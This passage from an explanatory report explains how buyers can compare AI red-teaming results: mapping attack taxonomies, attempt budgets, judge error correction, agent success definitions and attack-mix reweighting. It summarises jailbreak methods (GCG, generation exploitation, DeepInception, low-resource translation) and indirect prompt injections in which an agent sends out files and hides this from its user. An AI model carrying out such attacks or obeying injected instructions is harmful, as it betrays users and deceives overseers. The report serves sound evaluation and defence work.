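Real crosswalks rarely match categories one to one. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) maps the Japan AI Safety Institute's 11 types of attack to the categories of NIST and MITRE. The institute's single "Prompt Injection" type corresponds to six NIST categories. Two, NISTAML.015 and NISTAML.018, depend on how an attack arrives. The other four describe what it achieves: misaligned output (NISTAML.027), a stolen prompt (NISTAML.035), information leaked from users' conversations (NISTAML.036), or access to resources connected to the model (NISTAML.039). If an evaluator gives the attack on the company's agent both NISTAML.015 and NISTAML.039, a buyer who adds up the six counts will count it twice. Kiribuchi and colleagues write that NISTAML.015 and NISTAML.027 describe identical attacks with different objectives, and they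 chose to sort attacks by technical method to avoid such overlaps.

One scheme's "Prompt Injection" type corresponds to four MITRE techniques: prompt injection, jailbreaking, extracting the system prompt, and planting text in the documents that an assistant searches. The published tables list these matches but don't show whether the two categories are equal, one is narrower than the other, or they only partly overlap. The tables are a good guide to where to look, but a buyer would have to work out how each pair is related before converting any counts from one scheme to the other.

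For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 security advisories that mentioned LLM-related software and were published on GitHub between January 2025 and January 2026. An advisory is a public notice of a security flaw, and it usually includes a number from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's list of software faults, such as a missing password check. Two of the researchers then read a random sample of 100 advisories about LLM-related packages and labelled each with categories from OWASP's 2025 list.

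OWASP's supply chain category appeared in 44 of the 100 advisories. Those 44 included 37 of the 55 different CWE weaknesses in the whole sample. The most common weakness among them, a fault that lets an attacker run commands on the operating system, occurred only nine times. A reader who knows only that an advisory concerns the supply chain can therefore infer little about what was wrong with the code.

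Mapping CWE numbers back to OWASP categories is no easier. Command injection (CWE-77) occurred eight times with excessive agency, five times each with prompt injection and supply chain, and four times with careless handling of a model's output. A company that knew only the CWE number could not tell which OWASP category to use.

Part of the reason is that CWE describes the fault in the code, while OWASP's list describes how an application exposes it. Shifat and colleagues conclude that the two complement each other, which seems right, but also means that most of the pairings could never be "equal". Supply chain is probably an extreme case as well, because almost any flaw in a package that other software depends on could qualify.

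The OWASP labels also overlap. The category counts add up to 136 because 37 of the 100 advisories had more than one label. (The match with the 37 weaknesses is a coincidence.) Ten advisories had both the prompt injection and excessive agency labels. Converting each label separately and then adding up the results would count many of the flaws more than once.

### Mapping benchmarks onto a common grid

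Mapping every pair of schemes soon becomes impractical, since ten schemes make 45 pairs. An alternative is to map each scheme onto a common grid, as Iyer and colleagues did for benchmarks in May 2026.

The researchers began with 932 research papers from 2023 to 2026, taken from a database kept by Promptfoo. They had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro extract every named attack that works while a model is in use, leaving out tampering with training. This produced 6,366 mentions in 863 of the papers. Merging different names for the same attack, which required more than 50 hand-made groups of names, left 2,521 distinct attacks. They arranged these in a taxonomy with 507 leaves. Attacks from the papers filled 401 leaves, and the researchers added the other 106 for attacks they knew from elsewhere or considered possible.

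Each leaf then went into one cell of a grid with four rows and six columns. The rows are the attacker's goals: getting past safety rules, hijacking the system or its tools, stealing information, and disrupting the service. An attack belongs in the first row if it succeeds when the model writes something harmful, and in the second if it succeeds when the model takes an action, such as calling a tool.

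The columns depend on which defence the attack gets around:

| Column | Defence that would stop the attack |
|---|---|
| Instructional | A model that always follows the right person's instructions |
| Persuasion and deception | Safety training that resists social manipulation |
| Obfuscation | A model that decodes every disguise |
| Cross-modal | Safety measures that work equally well on images and sound |
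| Indirect injection | A model that never confuses outside data with instructions |
| Model internals | Protection of the model's architecture and internal workings |

Published research is concentrated in a small part of this grid. The row for getting past safety rules has 377 of the 507 leaves, or 74%, while the row for service disruption has 27.

Iyer and colleagues then placed three benchmarks on the grid:

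| Target | Cells covered | By which benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Getting past safety rules | Persuasion and obfuscation fully; instructional and cross-modal partly | HarmBench |
| Hijacking the system or its tools | Indirect injection | InjecAgent and AgentDojo |
| Stealing information | Indirect injection | InjecAgent and AgentDojo |
| Disrupting the service | None | None |

The three benchmarks cover at most six of the 24 cells (25%), or four without the two that HarmBench only partly covers. Adding AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT doesn't increase coverage, because they test cells that HarmBench already covers.

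In the paper's coverage table, InjecAgent and AgentDojo occupy the same two cells, and HarmBench occupies four others. This is why the three benchmarks cover six cells in total rather than eight. The abstract and main text are therefore wrong to describe all three as occupying "non-overlapping cells", though HarmBench does share no cell with either agent benchmark.

A second inconsistency is that the cell for stealing information by indirect injection is empty in the paper's count of leaves, yet both agent benchmarks cover it. InjecAgent alone has 544 such cases, made by combining 32 data-stealing attacks with 17 user tasks. The mismatch probably arose because Iyer and colleagues placed HarmBench's methods by looking up their leaves but placed the agent benchmarks by their mechanism and goal. Similar attacks ended up in different cells within one study, so separate firms could easily classify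 them differently too.

The low coverage figure also depends on weighting every cell equally. The six covered cells contain about 80% of the leaves. Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells because the number of leaves reflects what researchers have studied, and understudied attacks can still be dangerous. That reason is fair, but equal weights don't necessarily reflect danger any better. The cell for disrupting a service through obfuscation has one leaf, yet it counts as much as the cell for getting past safety rules through obfuscation, which has 125. A buyer can ignore both percentages and check the cells that matter for the product.

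The empty service disruption row is the more useful finding. None of the six benchmarks tests for this, although published attacks have made models generate up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens (the pieces of text a model produces while working out an answer) without making the answers wrong. A benchmark that scores only the answers would miss such an attack, and the owner would still pay for the extra tokens. The model internals column is also empty, but many attacks of that kind need access to the model's inner workings, so they matter less to a company that uses a model through a vendor's public interface.

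Some of the columns mix two properties. "Indirect injection" mainly describes how an attack arrives, while "obfuscation" describes a technique, so an encoded instruction in a web page fits both. Damianakis and Psounis make this criticism in their own comparison of schemes. Iyer and colleagues accept that some attacks combine columns, and say this is why they found no leaf for bypassing safety rules through indirect injection. Attackers who do that usually add persuasion or obfuscation to the injected text. A grid that separated the two properties would let the tester record both.

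Benchmarks that share a cell aren't necessarily equivalent, either. AgentDojo and InjecAgent are in the same two cells, but according to PIAtlas labels, 94% of AgentDojo's attack templates use structural spoofing and 89% use social engineering, compared with 20% and 0% of InjecAgent's. The sets are small, with 36 and 105 templates respectively, but the difference is large, and the grid doesn't show it. A model that resisted plain commands but obeyed messages pretending to come from its user would do well on InjecAgent and badly on AgentDojo.

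### How often people agree on a category

A crosswalk depends on different people putting the same attack in the same category. To test whether they do, Iyer and colleagues had two experts classify 115 attacks without seeing each other's answers. The experts chose the same cell of the grid for 86.1% of the attacks and the same leaf for 70.4%.

Some agreement happens by chance, especially when a few categories are very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and divides the result by the largest value it could have had:

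kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the cells, kappa was 0.84, which implies that chance would produce agreement on roughly 13% of the attacks. For the leaves, it was 0.70, almost the same as the raw agreement of 70.4%, because two people choosing among 507 leaves will hardly ever agree by chance.

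The experts disagreed about the leaf for 34 attacks. In 29 of these, one expert accepted Gemini's proposed label and the other preferred a more specific label from the same branch. For 18 of the 34, both leaves were in the same cell, so the disagreement wouldn't affect a comparison of cells. For the other 16, the leaves were in different cells, and these disagreements were concentrated in certain categories. The experts chose different cells for 6 of the 15 attacks (40%) in the information disclosure category. A good overall figure can therefore hide a category in which the labels are unreliable.

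Disagreements like these can change a success rate noticeably even when the assistant's behavior is identical. Suppose one evaluator puts 40 attacks in a category and 10 succeed, a rate of 25%. A second evaluator moves six of those attacks out of the category. The rate rises to 29% if all six had failed and falls to 12% if all six had succeeded.

Two separate firms would probably agree less often than these two experts, who shared a codebook and could see Gemini's suggested labels. Even so, one expert accepted 92% of the suggestions and the other only 72%. After discussing their disagreements, the experts agreed on the cell for 89.6% of the attacks, which suggests that clearer rules would resolve some disagreements but not all.

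Automatic labels have similar limits. When Iyer and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 reclassify 200 attacks that Gemini had labelled, the two models chose the same row for 94.5%, the same cell for 80.5% and the same leaf for 63.0%. For PIAtlas, Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 8,663 attack templates, and Damianakis labelled 300 of them without seeing its answers. The two chose exactly the same set of classes for 87.3% of those 300 templates, but exactly the same techniques for only 56%. The PIAtlas figures measure agreement between a model and one of the scheme's designers, so they don't show how well two outsiders would agree.

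All three comparisons support using broad categories rather than fine ones. A buyer mapping one report's categories onto another's should normally stop at PIAtlas's classes or the grid's cells, and use finer labels only where the evaluators have shown that people can apply them consistently. It also helps to have a second person label a sample and to report agreement separately for each category.

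### What a crosswalk cannot recover

Even a perfect mapping between two schemes can't split a total that an evaluator published without a breakdown. Suppose a buyer wants to compare two reports on prompt injection. One separates direct from indirect attacks. The other puts 120 direct and 80 indirect attacks in a single category and states only that 60 of the 200 succeeded, not which ones.

If all 60 successes came from direct attacks, the direct success rate is 60 out of 120, or 50%, and the indirect rate is zero. If all 60 came from indirect attacks, the indirect rate is 60 out of 80, or 75%, and the direct rate is zero. Any split in between is also possible, so the buyer knows only that the direct rate is between 0% and 50% and the indirect rate is between 0% and 75%.

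The two rates are linked because the direct and indirect successes must add up to 60. If the direct rate is 30%, there were 36 direct successes and 24 indirect ones, so the indirect rate is also 30%. But the report gives no evidence that this split is more likely than any other, so applying the overall rate of 30% to both kinds would be a guess.

The same reasoning works for any category. Suppose a category contains N attacks, n of them are the kind that interests the buyer, and S of the N succeeded. The number of successes of that kind is at most the smaller of n and S. The other attacks can account for at most N − n successes, so the minimum is S − (N − n), or zero if that is negative.

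| Direct attacks | Indirect attacks | Successes | Possible direct rate | Possible indirect rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 80 | 60 | 0% to 50% | 0% to 75% |
| 120 | 80 | 6 | 0% to 5% | 0% to 7.5% |
| 120 | 80 | 190 | 92% to 100% | 87.5% to 100% |
| 190 | 10 | 10 | 0% to 5.3% | 0% to 100% |

The second and third rows show that a total can be informative when nearly all the attacks failed or nearly all succeeded. But a low total gives little reassurance about a kind of attack that made up a small part of the test. In the last row, the overall success rate is only 5%, yet every indirect attack may have worked.

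If the report doesn't state how many attacks were direct, the buyer can't calculate these limits. A report that gives only "30% for prompt injection" is compatible with any direct rate from 0% to 100%.

Publishing two separate breakdowns usually gives only a range for the overlap between their categories. Suppose the evaluator adds that 48 of the 60 successes were direct and that 30 used role-play. The number of direct successes that used role-play could still be anything from 18 to 30. MLCommons v1.0 reports hazard and attack results separately, so it has the same limitation.

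Per-attack records remove this uncertainty. These are rows of data, one for each attack, with the four properties and the result:

| Attack | How it arrives | Technique | Aim | Turns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | Typed by the user | Role-play | Forbidden content | One | Succeeded |
| 002 | In a web page | Plain command | Stealing a file | One | Failed |
| 003 | In an email | Encoding | Misusing a tool | One | Succeeded |

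With all 200 rows, the buyer can count the successes of each kind. If 48 were direct and 12 indirect, the rates are exactly 40% and 15%. If the second report gives its assistant a direct rate of 20%, the first assistant's rate is clearly higher, which the buyer couldn't tell before seeing the records. The buyer still has to check that the evaluators scored the attacks alike and allowed similar numbers of attempts.

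The same rows also work with other schemes. A buyer who later needs results by technique can re-sort them without a new test. If OWASP or NIST changes its categories, someone can relabel the old results, as long as the evaluator recorded the properties that the new categories depend on.

A red-teaming firm can supply the records without giving away its collection of attacks, because the records don't have to include the prompts. If the firm won't release individual records, it can give the number of attacks and successes for each combination of the four properties. Those counts are enough to calculate the same rates, though some combinations will contain too few attacks for their rates to be reliable.

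## Checking what counts as success and how many attempts were allowed

Two evaluators can use identical categories and still report figures that a buyer can't compare. Suppose two firms test the same assistant with the same role-play jailbreaks. Firm A sends each prompt once and has a person read every answer. Firm B sends each prompt 50 times and counts a goal as reached if any answer lacks a stock refusal such as "I can't help with that". Firm B will almost certainly report a higher attack success rate.

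### What the rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate, in the way that an opinion poll estimates how a whole country would vote. The quantity behind the estimate is the probability that an attack succeeds. That probability has no definite value until somebody writes down a threat model, which in their framework has three parts:

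- The success criterion describes exactly which responses count as undesirable behaviour. The judge in a test only approximates it.
- The goal distribution is the full range of harmful requests that the tested requests should represent.
- The conditions are the attacker's limits and resources, such as access to the model and the number of tries.

A comparison of two figures is sound if the probabilities behind them are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each test measures its own probability accurately (measurement validity).

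Chouldechova and colleagues draw a parallel with medical trials. Comparing a new treatment's two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate would be incoherent, however many patients took part. Comparing three-year survival in both groups would be coherent, but it would be invalid if the trial lost track of patients who died at home. Confidence intervals fix neither problem, because they only account for chance variation in the sample.

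To check coherence, the buyer needs to know how each evaluator calculated the attack success rate. In published jailbreak research, Chouldechova and colleagues often found that the rate's definition was ambiguous and that the accompanying code didn't include the calculation.

### One attempt or many

More attempts give an attacker more chances, and the effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose every attempt at a goal succeeds with the same probability, p, regardless of what happened before. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore:

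1 − (1 − p)^K

For an attack that works 1% of the time, the formula gives:

| Attempts | Probability of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 90 | 60% |
| 392 | 98% |

Chouldechova and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in a published comparison of two jailbreaks, GCG and generation exploitation, on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. GCG is an automated search for strings that make a model stop refusing. Generation exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. The original researchers reported success rates of 31% for GCG and 89% for generation exploitation, and concluded that generation exploitation was more effective. But they had drawn a single GCG response per request, using the string from the end of a 500-step search. For generation exploitation, they had drawn eight responses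 under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one.

Generation exploitation's 89% is based on the best of 392 responses, while GCG's 31% is based on one. Generation exploitation may still be the better attack, but these figures aren't evidence of that. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest making the test fairer by giving GCG 392 tries with strings from different steps of its search.

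To see how much the settings themselves mattered, they drew 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting. On the 13B model, the success rate for a single response stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature is the main control on randomness). The share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries still rose as randomness increased. Extra randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but it gave a small chance to others that had almost never succeeded before, and those small chances added up over 49 tries. On the smaller 7B model, the single-response rate rose more clearly with temperature, so the settings themselves had some effect there.

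Repeating an unmodified request can work nearly as well as using an elaborate jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0, and got at least one success for 83% of them. The study that supplied the requests had given 17 jailbreaks about 50 tries each. Its best result on this model was 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. Its baseline for unmodified requests was 31%, but it tried each request only once. Giving the unmodified requests 50 tries reduces the best jailbreak's lead from 57 percentage points to 5.

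The 83% and the 88% aren't strictly comparable because the two studies used different judges. A temperature of 2.0 is also unusually high, but Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a similar effect at 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. They sent 50 requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak. None succeeded with one try each, but 50% succeeded at least once with 100 tries each, according to a judge that scores how specific and convincing an answer is. An informal check by hand put the figure at about 42%.

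Changing the number of attempts allowed also reversed one of Nguyen and colleagues' rankings. On the model Vicuna 7B, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded for 64% of requests when it could draw up to 25 responses for each. DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, drew one response per request and succeeded for 32%. When the researchers allowed each attack up to five responses per request, DeepInception succeeded for 66% and the rewriting attack for 16%.

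The number of responses may not explain the whole reversal, because the researchers also cut rewriting from five parallel searches to one. They ran each test only once and did no significance tests, but a gap of 50 percentage points across 50 requests is unlikely to be due to chance. The models are small and two date from 2023, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products.

### When some goals are harder than others

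The simple formula usually overestimates the effect of extra tries because it assumes that all goals are equally hard. Anthropic's September 2026 system card (a report on a model's tests) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives both kinds of count. The security company Gray Swan supplied an automated attacker that plants instructions in material a coding agent reads, and 9.26% of its attempts succeeded. With 200 tries at each of 40 scenarios, the formula predicts at least one success in practically all of them, but the attacker succeeded in only 31.

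*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a similar result. CAISI staff tried five injected tasks on an agent running a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25, whereas the formula gives almost 100%.

For example, suppose attacks succeed on 2% of tries for half the goals and never succeed for the other half, so the average success rate is 1%. After 90 tries per goal, attackers will have reached about 84% of the easier goals and none of the others. The overall rate is then 42%, whereas the formula gives 60%. More tries cannot raise the overall rate above 50%.

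*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) allows for differences in difficulty by assuming that the success probabilities of different goals follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The expected success rate after N tries is then 1 − B(a, b + N)/B(a, b), where B is the beta function. With a = 1 and b = 99, the average for one try is again 1%, and the formula simplifies to N/(N + 99), which gives 48% after 90 tries.

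In the experiments in *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), no single Beta curve fits all the goals, because many never succeeded in 100 tries while others succeeded almost every time. Adding a separate share of goals with no chance of success didn't fully solve the problem, so any extrapolation from one try to many is rough. If the attempts are independent and the attacker doesn't learn from them, the simple formula gives an upper bound on the success rate over many tries.

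The per-attempt rate also sets upper and lower limits on the per-goal rate. If every goal got K attempts and a share A of all attempts succeeded, the share of goals reached is at least A, which happens when the successes fall on as few goals as possible. It is at most K × A, or 100% if that is smaller. With ten attempts per goal, a per-attempt rate of 4% means the per-goal rate could be anywhere from 4% to 40%.

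These limits don't apply if the testers stopped at the first success on each goal. For example, a test might allow ten tries for each of two goals, one that always succeeds and one that never does. Testers who use all 20 tries will report a 50% success rate, while those who stop at the first success on each goal will make 11 attempts and report 9%.

The choice of unit can change which model looks safer. When Gray Swan's attacker targeted agents that operate a computer through its screen, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and five against Claude Opus 5. But the attacker succeeded in two scenarios against Fable 5.1 and only one against Opus 5, so Fable 5.1 looks worse when successes are counted by scenario. Anthropic notes that differences between such small numbers can't be distinguished from noise.

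### Equal budgets with different attackers or systems

Success rates depend on the strength of the attack as well as the number of attempts. Gray Swan also trained a stronger attacker for the same 40 coding scenarios. Both attackers had 200 attempts at each scenario, and the stronger one succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 56.87% of them, compared with 9.26% for the weaker one. In CAISI's tests, attacks that red-teamers developed for the model being tested succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack.

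The system tested can also differ from the one named in the report. Anthropic's safety filters pass some requests to an older model. In the test with the weaker attacker, that older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 95% of the Fable 5.1 requests that received a valid response. No attack succeeded among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.26% therefore describes both models together, but mostly the older one. Anthropic also corrected an error in previous system cards, which had labelled some runs "without thinking" even though the model could reason before answering.

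Attack success rates also depend on the agent's environment. VentureBeat reported that none of 200 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment. When the model used a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

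### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

A judge can miss real successes and can count failures as successes. Two rates describe its performance:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that the judge marks as successes.

Let α be the true success rate. A share α of all attempts really succeed, and the judge counts a fraction TPR of those. The remaining 1 − α fail, and the judge counts a fraction FPR of those. On average, the reported rate will be:

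expected ASR = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that have the same true success rate, 50%. Call them X and Y. The judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, but it makes different mistakes on them:

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| FPR | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Reported rate | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 60% | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46% |

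A reader who saw only the reported rates would think Y was safer. An evaluator who knows the error rates can remove the distortion by solving the equation for α:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For X, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50, and for Y, (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.50. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) covers its use with language models as judges, where the error rates come from a sample of responses that people have labelled.

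The labelled sample should come from the system being tested. If an evaluator corrected Y's score with X's error rates, the result would be (0.46 − 0.30) / 0.60, or about 27%. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), evaluators can reuse one set of error rates for several models only if the judge makes the same errors on all of them.

Judges don't always meet that condition. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 jailbreak study in which two judges often mistook a safe type of response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, a mistake they rarely made with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet, reversing the order.

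Judge errors tend to make safe systems look worse and unsafe ones look better. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) illustrates this with the same error rates as X's. At those rates, a system that resisted every attack would still have a measured attack success rate of 30%, and one that gave in every time would have a rate of 90%. The errors also shrink the measured differences between systems, so a real gap of 10 points between two products would appear as 6.

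A buyer who has set a limit on the true success rate can convert it into a limit on the judge's score, using the method in *Noisy but Valid* (2026). If the limit on the true rate is 5%, the limit on the judge's score is 33% for X (0.30 + 0.60 × 0.05) and 19% for Y.

Correction makes a figure less biased but less certain, because the judge's error rates are estimates. Suppose X's 60% came from 1,000 attempts, and people had labelled 50 real successes and 50 failures to measure the judge's error rates. The corrected rate would be 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 64%. The uncertainty is much greater when the judge can barely distinguish success from failure. With a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45, a change of one percentage point in the reported rate moves the corrected rate by ten percentage points.

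In simulations from *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), several kinds of judge bias made tests on uncorrected judge scores find false differences far more often than the intended 5% of the time. Tests that combined the scores with human labels found false differences close to 5% of the time.

A reported rate of zero may be impossible to correct. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge for agents that handle transactions caught only about a fifth of the types of failure in its test. When such a judge finds nothing, the evaluator needs independent human labels to learn how much the judge missed.

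Repeated attempts magnify false positives. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that, if its errors were independent, a judge with an FPR of 1% could wrongly count about 39.5% of goals as reached after 50 failed attempts at each (1 − 0.99^50, the same formula as for repeated attacks). The correction formula above applies to single attempts, so an evaluator who reports results by goal must also check the judge's accuracy by goal.

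### Judges that look for different things

Judges can also disagree because they use different definitions of success. Nguyen and colleagues scored their eight attacks in three ways. Keyword matching counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success. A trained classifier scores how risky an answer is. The language model Qwen3-30B follows StrongREJECT's scoring instructions, as it did for the unmodified requests. Here are the results for three of the attacks across all three target models:

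| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive prompts | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

One of the eight attacks translates requests into low-resource languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, which have little text for models to learn from. It was the most successful attack by keyword matching, with 144 successes in 150 cases, and the least successful according to Qwen3-30B, with four. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 50 of Vicuna's answers to this attack and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, which isn't a refusal but doesn't help the attacker.

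No judge was always the strictest. The classifier counted far more successes than Qwen3-30B for translation and far fewer for the other two attacks in the table. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels, so they couldn't measure any judge's error rates. Qwen3-30B had also helped to run some of the attacks. Their review of Vicuna's answers is still good evidence that keyword matching badly misjudged translation. A buyer should expect inflated rates from any report that defines success as the absence of a refusal, especially for attacks that confuse the model.

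A success rate can also overstate the danger if complying with the test requests would not clearly break the rules, even when the judge recognises compliance perfectly. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that a jailbreak study had classed as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activities. They judged that complying would clearly break the rules in one case, might break them in seven, and would not in two. Several of the requests asked only whether the model could do something. The study had reported a success rate of over 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

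### Success for agents

A chatbot does harm through its text, but an agent can start an attacker's task, finish it or bungle it. Evaluators draw the line in different places. Suppose a tester runs the earlier attack, in which a supplier's web page makes an agent send out a company file, 100 times, with these invented results:

| What the agent did | Runs |
|---|---|
| Ignored the instruction | 60 |
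| Opened the file for the attacker but sent nothing | 15 |
| Sent the file to a mistyped address | 10 |
| Sent the file to the attacker and told the user | 5 |
| Sent the file to the attacker and hid this from the user | 10 |

The attack success rate is 40% if any step toward the attacker's goal counts as success. The judge in *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, gives one verdict using this definition and another on whether the agent achieved the malicious goal.

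The rate is 15% if the agent has to complete the attacker's task, which is how CAISI defines a successful hijacking.

The attack success rate is 10% if the agent also has to hide what it did. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition that usually required both the action and its concealment. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, a program checked the agent's actions and a judge scored its visible reply for concealment. Seven others used only the check on actions and two used only the check on the reply, so the overall rate mixes three definitions of success.

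Participants in the competition made 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2%. Success rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, and would probably have been higher without the concealment rule. CAISI, which helped to analyse the data, also looked at whether attackers had succeeded at least once against each model. Every model failed by that measure, since even the lowest rate was above zero.

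Some researchers record outcomes in more detail. *AgentArmor* (2025) uses four labels: the attack failed, the agent did part of the attacker's task, the agent did the task with the wrong details, or the agent completed it. The invented runs would divide into 60 failed, 15 partial, 10 with the wrong details and 15 completed. *VPI-Bench* (2025) labels attempting and completing the attacker's task separately. It also separates agents that made no attempt because they recognised the attack from those that made no attempt without recognising it. This is useful because an agent that failed to notice an instruction might obey a more prominent one.

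The ten runs with the mistyped address are hard to classify. The attacker got nothing, so a test of the attacker's exact goal would count them as failures, but the file may still have left the company. *DefenseComposer* (2026) handles partial results by separately recording whether the attacker achieved that exact goal, whether the agent completed the user's task, and which tool calls could change files or other outside data. The tool calls alone don't prove that an attack worked, because the user may have asked for a file to be changed. Recording whether the agent completed the user's task is also valuable, because an agent that stopped work at the first suspicious sentence would resist many injections but be useless.

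Completing an attacker's task doesn't necessarily cause damage. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to sending out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The 57% success rate is an average over all five. CAISI recommends looking at each task separately, because a low success rate for stealing data may matter more than a high one for sending a harmless email. To estimate damage in its own business, a buyer also needs to know what the agent can access and whether someone could undo its actions.

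### A checklist for two reports

Before comparing two success rates, a buyer should answer these questions for both reports. If the answers differ, the right-hand column gives the remedy.

| Question | Can the buyer correct a difference afterwards? |
|---|---|
| Does the rate count attempts or goals? | Yes, with the result of every attempt, grouped by goal |
| How many tries did each goal get? | Yes, by reducing the larger number to the smaller |
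| Did the testers stop at the first success? | Yes, by comparing the goals reached within the same number of tries |
| What counted as success? | Yes, if both evaluators kept the responses or action logs, so that one judge can score them all |
| How often was the judge wrong? | Partly, with a human-labelled sample from each system |
| Which requests or injected tasks did the testers use? | Only for those that appear in both tests |
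| Could the attacker learn from failures or train on the scenarios? | No |
| Which model, settings, tools and filters did the testers attack? | No |

To estimate the success rate with fewer attempts, the buyer needs to know how many attempts at each goal succeeded. Suppose c of n independent attempts at a goal succeeded. The chance that K of the n attempts, picked at random, include at least one success is 1 − C(n − c, K)/C(n, K), where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. With two successes in ten attempts, the chance for three attempts is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The average of this chance over all goals is the success rate the evaluator would expect with three attempts.

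If the attacker adapted after each failure, the order of the attempts matters, and the buyer should count the goals reached in the first three. This count is approximate, because an attacker who expected ten tries may have used the early ones to explore. Estimating a ten-try result from a three-try test is harder, because it requires an assumption about the goals the attacker did not reach.

Chouldechova and colleagues warn that such corrections are often infeasible unless the evaluator logged the experiment in great detail. They ran new experiments for their re-analysis because the existing logs weren't enough. Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping every prompt and response in order, including failed calls and retries, along with the scores that led the testers to stop or select an answer. They also recommend recording the judge's version, instructions and success threshold. With those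 records, a buyer can apply the same definition of success and number of tries to both reports, then adjust for any difference in their mix of attacks.

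## Adjusting for different mixes of attacks, and re-testing where that fails

Evaluators who agree on categories, judges and attempt budgets can still publish misleading totals if one of them ran more of the hard attacks. Suppose two evaluators each ran 1,000 attacks, with these successes:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks | 40 of 800 (5%) | 6 of 200 (3%) |
| Indirect attacks | 80 of 200 (40%) | 240 of 800 (30%) |
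| All attacks | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | 246 of 1,000 (24.6%) |

System B did better against both kinds of attack, yet its overall attack success rate is twice as high. Indirect attacks worked far more often against both systems, and System B faced four times as many of them.

Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, and it also occurs in real evaluations of language models. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) tested whether training a model to reduce one kind of bias made other kinds worse. The combined results showed no such effect, but separating them by context revealed significant losses on ambiguous questions about disability, physical appearance and sexual orientation.

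### Re-weighting to a common mix

The remedy is to apply one attack mix to both systems. The buyer chooses a weight for each category, with the weights adding up to 1, then multiplies each category's success rate by its weight and adds the results:

adjusted rate = (weight of direct × direct rate) + (weight of indirect × indirect rate)

With equal weights, System A scores 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40% = 22.5%, and System B scores 0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 30% = 16.5%.

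System B would win under any shared weights because it is better in both categories. Its lead ranges from 2 points if every attack is direct to 10 points if every attack is indirect. The weights matter more when each system is better in one category. A System C with rates of 8% for direct attacks and 25% for indirect ones would tie with System B at equal weights, lose if most attacks are direct, and win if most are indirect. Buyers who calculate this break-even point may find they only need to agree on which type of attack is more common, not on exact weights.

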